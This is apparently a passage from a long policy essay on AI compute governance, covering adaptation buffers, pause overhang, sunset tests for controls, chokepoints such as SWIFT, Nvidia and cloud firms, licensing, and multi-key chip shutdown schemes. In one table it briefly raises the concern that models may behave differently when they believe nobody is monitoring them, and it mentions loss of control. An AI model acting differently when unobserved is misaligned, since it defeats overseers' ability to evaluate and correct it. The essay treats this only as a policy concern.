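Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a more modest use for delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes two targets for policy: the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so governments can keep finding the few developers working there, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year.

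Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Permanent controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

She therefore recommends treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when experts can clearly predict a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. In between, governments and companies could prepare, for example by training the staff of water and power companies, building defensive software with the newest models, stockpiling protective equipment or expanding disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had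 already called for more of this work alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do.

Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. Keeping new models private for a while also lengthens it, by delaying its end, and Toner supports limited restrictions for that purpose.

How much time a chokepoint buys depends on what counts as widely available. The table estimates this from the gap between open and closed models and the rates at which the compute needed falls, both discussed earlier. The longer estimates assume the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year.

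| What ends the buffer | Time after a frontier model first has the capability |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes an open-weight model that matches it | about 4 to 7 months |
| A developer with a hundredth of the original budget can train a match | 1.7 to 6.2 years |
| A group with 16 H100s can train a match within a year | 2.7 to 15 years |

For misuse, the period in the first row matters most now. A compute threshold does little to lengthen it, because the companies that publish the best open models are large and can train them legally. Governments would have to delay publication of the most dangerous models to gain the extra years in the other rows. Buterin's rule of thumb, that a supercomputer's abilities reach a laptop in about five years, falls within the range in the last row.

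### Do defences arrive in time?

Software companies can often write a fix within days, but their customers take longer to install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals that hadn't updated their computers. A buffer of four to seven months would have given those hospitals enough time to install the patch, if somebody had made them do it.

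AI could also greatly reduce the work needed for formal verification, one of the most thorough defences. It uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Human experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. If AI models could write such proofs routinely, developers could eliminate whole classes of software flaws before attackers' models were good enough to find them.

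But each proof covers only the properties someone chose to specify. Even if a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error, an attacker could still use a stolen password or a mistake in another program. Companies would also have to install the corrected versions, which would take as long as it does now.

Proving that a program is correct also doesn't fix flaws in the mathematics it relies on. A flawless program would still expose its users' data if it used a broken encryption method. Replacing an encryption method takes years. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break some of the most widely used methods. The US standards agency began a competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

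That schedule was acceptable because the danger was visible decades ahead. If a frontier AI model found a serious weakness in an encryption method, and open models could find it a few months later, eight years would be far too long. Hospitals, banks and governments would also need time to install the replacement. Changing the encryption would not protect messages that a spy had already copied.

The prospects for biological defences look worse. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later. Even that exceptionally fast effort took longer than the current gap between closed and open models, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Governments can buy masks and build monitoring systems before they know which pathogen to expect, so those are better uses of a short buffer.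 Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Her suggested defences included screening DNA orders along the lines of President Biden's AI order, which is no longer in force.

Institutions may be slowest of all. The US government proposed identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024 and still hasn't finalised them. The Chip Security Act has spent a year and a half in Congress with bipartisan support. If a law takes two or three years and an open model takes six months, legislators have to act on forecasts or give an agency the power to act for them.

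Only part of software security therefore looks likely to improve fast enough without a longer delay. Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work, and expects it to fail if several threats arrive together within a few years. She also limits the idea to misuse. She is much less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control, because people have long experience with criminals using dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

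### Would the delay make things worse?

One objection is that progress would build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ended. Suppose factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms during a two-year pause. If total compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, developers would resume with the equivalent of 144 times as much compute. Without the pause, they would have had the same increase gradually, with more chances to notice problems. If factories also stopped making chips, the increase would be ninefold or, more likely, smaller, since researchers with very little compute would run fewer experiments.

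In its simplest form, Buterin's switch would make this worse, because the first signed message after a pause would restart every chip. The bodies could instead sign messages that let all chips run at a tenth of normal speed, then a fifth, and so on. This would still treat all owners the same.

Plan A handles the problem by letting AI advance under a ceiling, but it also involves building many data centres, which would speed up a race if the deal failed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a safeguard in which China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's army. If the deal ended, each country would be expected to destroy its machines rather than let its rival seize them. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, concludes that building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious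 concern, inspectors can reliably verify the data centres, and the destruction would really happen. Forethought's doubts about mutual shutdown apply to the last condition. If that condition does not hold, a strict limit on new chips is safer.

Others worry that temporary powers will stay and spread, as bank monitoring did. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, expected to run old server chips at home once they became cheap and feared having to register them. Buterin argues that people would strongly resist extending the switch to consumer hardware because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. That seems optimistic, since most laptops are online every day. He also leaves consumer chips out and settles for less than a complete shutdown, which is better protection.

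In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adopt it. They would put resilience first, strengthening society's defences rather than restricting who can have powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses nuclear weapons to warn how much effort restriction can take. Controlling them has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

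They are right about the order of spending. Better hospital security and disease monitoring are useful whether or not AI becomes dangerous, and neither requires anyone to register their chips. But the slowness of organisations is also a reason to want more time. A hospital has to find money, test new software and train its staff, while an attacker only has to download a model. Resilience can also do little about an AI system that its own developer can't control. A short delay on the most dangerous releases would support resilience work, but an open-ended system of control could compete with it for money and attention.

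### How should the controls end?

The agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This condition has no date attached, and a cautious official could always say that it hadn't been met. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint about Plan A, calling it only half a deal because the plan explains how governments would see all the compute but provides no real procedures for making decisions.

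A date alone would also be risky, because the controls might lapse just before a vaccine or a new security system was ready. A law could use both. The powers would end after, say, two years unless legislators voted to renew them, and published tests could end them sooner. Each control would need a named danger, since otherwise officials could replace one justification with another. The tests might look like this:

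| Danger | Evidence that would end the control |
|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Independent testers using the best available model fail to break into a random sample of hospitals and power companies |
| Engineered pathogens | Suppliers screen nearly all DNA orders, and a surprise drill shows that equipment reaches hospitals in time |
| Loss of control | Outside evaluators can reliably predict how new models behave when nobody appears to be monitoring them |

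The last test is the hardest to write because researchers don't yet have a measurement they trust for it. Whoever runs the tests should have a budget that doesn't depend on the controls.

The law also needs a rule for when the control stops working, because a government may have to keep lowering the threshold to control the same capability. Legislators could set a floor in advance, such as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If the threshold had to go below that floor, the control would end, and the government would have to rely on its defences or openly ask for new powers. Customer records should also expire, and the law should require their deletion.

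If the switch is built into chips, engineers could build in the time limit too. A chip might enforce a pause for at most 104 weeks and then run without signatures. This would stop governments from quietly extending the pause, but it would also rule out extensions for good reasons, and a developer with a dangerous project would know exactly how long to wait.

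## Who gains power from controlling compute?

Any chokepoint that lets a government stop a dangerous AI project also lets it stop a harmless one, or a rival's. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this power comes from. Networks that move money, goods or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that everybody else uses. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to cut off an adversary, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, and to collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which it calls the panopticon effect.

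If Farrell and Newman are right, a state that gains control of a chokepoint is usually well placed to gain surveillance power too. This is awkward for supporters of compute oversight, who present chokepoints as an alternative to surveillance.

### What happened to SWIFT

SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, has carried payment messages between banks since 1977. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send 6.5 billion messages a year.

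In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of the records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly searched them for several years to find people financing terrorism.

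Governments have used SWIFT as a chokepoint. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the EU opposed cutting the banks off again, but SWIFT removed the main ones after the United States threatened it with sanctions.

SWIFT was unusually useful for surveillance because every message described a payment. ASML's order book lists sales of machines to a few chipmakers, so a government that controlled ASML would learn almost nothing about individuals. It would learn more from a cloud company's bills, and most from a chatbot company's servers. The panopticon effect therefore gets stronger along the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chatbots.

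Law also affects how a country uses this kind of power. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States had similar power over the internet because so much traffic passed through American companies. It used that power to gather intelligence but mostly avoided cutting other countries off, partly because its own laws and policies favoured an open internet. A compute law could do the opposite by allowing officials to stop chip shipments but forbidding them to collect data about the chips' users.

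### Which states hold the compute?

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of AI computing capacity.

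These figures show where the chips are. American companies also own many chips in other countries, so Washington's influence extends beyond its own share.

TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies Farrell and Newman's theory to compute and describes three tiers of states. The US government had written a similar hierarchy into law in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into groups.

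| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | 18 countries or territories, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Most of the world | Including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries | Including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

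A country in the middle group could have doubled its limit by signing an agreement with the United States. The rule also divided the EU's single market, putting ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle one.

The limits had little to do with any particular level of danger. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The rule would have let Poland train a frontier model of that size but not build an AI industry to rival America's.

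After protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Most of the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the later rule that added licences for five countries removed it. Morrison Foerster notes that the government also dropped the planned controls on exporting some models' parameters. But it kept the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The government can therefore still require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Brazil.

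China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven of them, and some car factories abroad soon stopped production for lack of magnets. In October it announced that it would also require licences for foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American law covers foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to many more subsidiaries.

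Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain. But the truce shows that a country can use one chokepoint to bargain over another, even if controls on the second were supposed to protect security.

Countries also respond to chokepoints by building alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, so Germany tried to develop wireless communication. Huawei is now doing something similar for China by developing AI chips. A government that uses AI chips to win trade concessions encourages its rivals to stop depending on them, which makes it harder to prevent a dangerous training run by controlling access to chips.

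### Nvidia enforces rules and fights them

Export controls turn chip companies into enforcers, because the companies decide which orders to fill. A Bloomberg story listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute* reports that Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress it had blocked several Super Micro deals over concerns about who would use the hardware. Nvidia also requires foreign neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence tool.

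A company that Nvidia turns away may not know why it lost the order, and it may have no government decision to challenge. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave, an American neocloud that competes with some of the foreign companies Nvidia now checks. Those companies might reasonably want someone else to do the checking, even if Nvidia acts in good faith.

Nvidia also has a financial interest in finding few problems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. By December 2026 he had acknowledged to Congress that banned chips had leaked to China.

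Nvidia also lobbies over the rules it helps to enforce. It called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" when the government published it. Later in 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left that measure out of the annual defence bill. Some of Nvidia's objections were reasonable, but few other companies affected by chip rules have as much access to the president.

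The government has also acquired a financial interest. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. When Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, the government's share was to be 25 per cent. An official deciding whether an export is dangerous should not also have to consider how much a refusal would cost the Treasury.

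### Cloud companies and their rivals

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Microsoft and Amazon also sell their own AI models while renting hardware to other developers. If the law made these companies check large customers, they would be policing their competitors.

Even a limited check would give cloud companies useful information. If a developer's use of compute suddenly rose tenfold, its cloud company could guess that a much larger model was on the way, months before the public heard about it. The company may already know about the increase from its billing records, but a legal duty to investigate would give it a reason to ask what the training run was for.

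A cloud company could also use safety as an excuse to delay a rival. Cloud companies can act very quickly. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, citing violent posts, and Parler was offline for around a month. Rivalry can be reason enough to cut a customer off. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could use other models instead, but a developer that lost access to its chips halfway through a training run on 50,000 of them would find it much harder to move.

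An independent auditor could reduce the conflict by checking any customer that competes with its cloud provider. The provider would report the customer's chip-hours to the auditor and carry out any lawful order to suspend service, but the auditor would question the customer and keep its answers.

### Would licences protect incumbents?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing the most advanced models would concentrate power. Licensed companies and the governments supervising them would have full access to the technology, while everyone else would have to use whatever limited version the companies chose to sell. Howard argued that this imbalance would be very dangerous if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development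 open.

Licensing could also help big companies because much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed. Suppose a licence requires $2 million of testing, security and legal work. At the rental prices used earlier, that would add about 14 per cent to the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.4 per cent at California's threshold of 10^26. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards, and officials often need their expertise.

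Howard's argument is convincing against a low threshold or a broad power to refuse licences, but weaker against a duty to report very large training runs. A start-up that can spend $140 million on one run can probably afford the paperwork, and a regulator that only receives reports can't choose who competes.

CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that the AI industry seems likely to become less competitive, because the supply chain, the economics of development and the preference for ever bigger models all favour established companies. Avoiding licences would not remove those advantages.

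### Would a race spread power any better?

Scott Alexander makes a stronger version of this reply in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He expects that if nobody slows the race and humans keep control of AI, one company will win. It might dominate AI as Google dominates search, but it would also collect most of the income that now goes to workers. Its government might then merge with it, seize it or lose power to it, and ordinary people would have little influence in any of these cases.

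In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that superintelligence would be extremely useful for winning a domestic political struggle, whereas a president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal for that.

Both arguments depend on AI becoming far more powerful than it is now. If it develops more like earlier software, competition law could deal with a dominant company, and the risk of giving governments new powers would matter more.

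Plan A includes several measures to spread power:

- The duty to publish research also covers the values that developers train their models to have.
- The shared ceiling on capabilities makes the leaders wait while others catch up.
- Other countries receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce.
- Each government regulates its own companies, so there is no single world regulator.

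The ceiling and the published research work well together. A company with a quarter of the leader's compute would need about four times as long for the same training run, but it could still reach the ceiling and sell a competitive model. Without a ceiling, the leader would have started a larger training run by then.

Publishing the research would also make chips more important, because companies that all know the best methods would differ mainly in how much compute they can get. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of compute, so the plan would shift power from the companies with the best secrets to the two governments that license the chips.

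Countries other than the two main powers would have little say. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their share of the benefits "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. A country given a data centre as a gesture could lose its supply of new chips if it displeased either power.

Alexander also doubts that competition between countries would protect people from their own government. The United States could order foreign AI companies to block American users, and Alexander expects them to obey, as foreign websites generally do now. Some people would get around the block, but most wouldn't know how.

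Plan A might not keep private companies in charge, even in the United States. A commenter on the launch post for *AI 2040* objects that the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies, even though the Defense Production Act might provide a legal basis for one and voters might like the idea. The inspections would make a takeover easier, because the government would already know where all the chips were and how the companies used them.

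### Who settles disputes?

The plan makes rules mainly by letting everyone see the research and then negotiate. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's own summary: if one side dislikes what another is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

The July 2026 essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal. It objects to one of the plan's examples, in which countries ban a training practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The essay argues that a treaty is supposed to replace that kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. Otherwise, two rivals would make their economies easy to cripple and then have only threats to settle disputes.

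A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author thought that openness about research and the threat of a mutual halt would still be better than no agreement. That may be true, but it leaves unclear what a government would be signing.

In a follow-up comment, the essay's author questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Experts would probably disagree, and each government would suspect the other of using safety as a pretext. A halt might also hurt the United States and China unequally. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If the US economy also depended more on AI than China's, China might be tempted to trigger a shutdown during an unrelated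 crisis.

A formal procedure for settling disputes wouldn't be enough. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI agreement would need a rule for replacing arbitrators when a member refused to cooperate, and an interim measure, such as pausing only the disputed training run, while the arbitrators decided.

### What could limit the people in control?

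Splitting control among several key-holders prevents any one of them from allowing a forbidden run alone. It may not prevent one of them from shutting everything down. Suppose there are n bodies and chips need signatures from m of them to keep working:

refusals needed to stop the chips = n − m + 1

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chips | Signatures that get around a pause |
|---|---|---|
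| 3 of 3 (Buterin's proposal) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

Under Buterin's proposal, a government that captured one of the three bodies could switch off every participating chip in the world. Requiring three signatures out of five would reduce that risk, but would be no better at preventing collusion. Key-holders also need different interests if they are to check one another. European politicians protested when they learned about the American searches of SWIFT's records, but the EU's dominant coalition quietly accepted the searches as long as Washington shared the results.

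Court review can stop officials from going beyond the powers a law gives them. The Ninth Circuit did this when it blocked FinCEN's cash reporting order in San Diego. But a 2018 law largely exempts American export controls from the normal rules on public consultation and judicial review. A compute law should not copy that exemption. Judges also can't review an order that nobody affected knows about, and a start-up in Brazil might struggle to bring a case in Washington. Courts offer little protection if the law gives officials very broad powers.

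Published criteria make favouritism harder. Anybody can calculate a chip's total processing performance, so a company can tell whether officials have applied the limit correctly. A decision based on "national security" or a private conversation with the president is much harder to check. Published criteria can still be unfair. The AI Diffusion Rule specified exactly how many chips Poland could buy, but that didn't make the number reasonable. Governments can also change their criteria faster than companies can build data centres, so a rule could guarantee existing licences for a fixed period unless officials find a specific danger.

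A right of appeal helps a company that has lost access to compute by mistake or because of a rival. The appeal process for the American trade blacklist is a poor model. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it, and the same committee hears the company's request to be removed.

An appeal should go to somebody who didn't make the original decision, and it needs a deadline. At $2 per chip per hour, a developer that keeps 10,000 rented H100s idle during an appeal loses about $14 million a month, and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. Letting every disputed run continue until the appeal ends would be too risky, but a regulator could let the developer use the chips for other work and compensate it if the appeal succeeds. The right to appeal should also cover refusals that Nvidia or a cloud company makes under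 a legal duty.

Some middle powers already have the means to block a deal that serves only Washington and Beijing. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, South Korea is home to two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan has TSMC. A vote backed by control of a vital part would give these countries much more influence than an observer's seat. But they depend on American technology and military protection, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 after American pressure.

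Countries without a chokepoint could cooperate to build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that "bridge powers" share computing infrastructure, specialised data and the cost of preparing it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding agreements to buy from one another, which would give their companies reliable customers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

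Europe's 5 per cent share of compute might already be enough to train a frontier model. If it amounts to about a million H100-equivalents, those chips could in theory perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. But they are spread over many sites and busy with other work, and American companies run much of Europe's cloud market. European governments would gain independence only if they controlled some of the hardware.

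Giving more countries a veto can also delay urgent decisions. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all had to approve the suspension of a dangerous training run, its developer might finish before they agreed. Their approval is better suited to less urgent decisions, such as lowering a threshold, extending a pause or letting inspectors see a new kind of data. One regulator could still order an emergency stop, which would lapse after a few days unless the others confirmed it.
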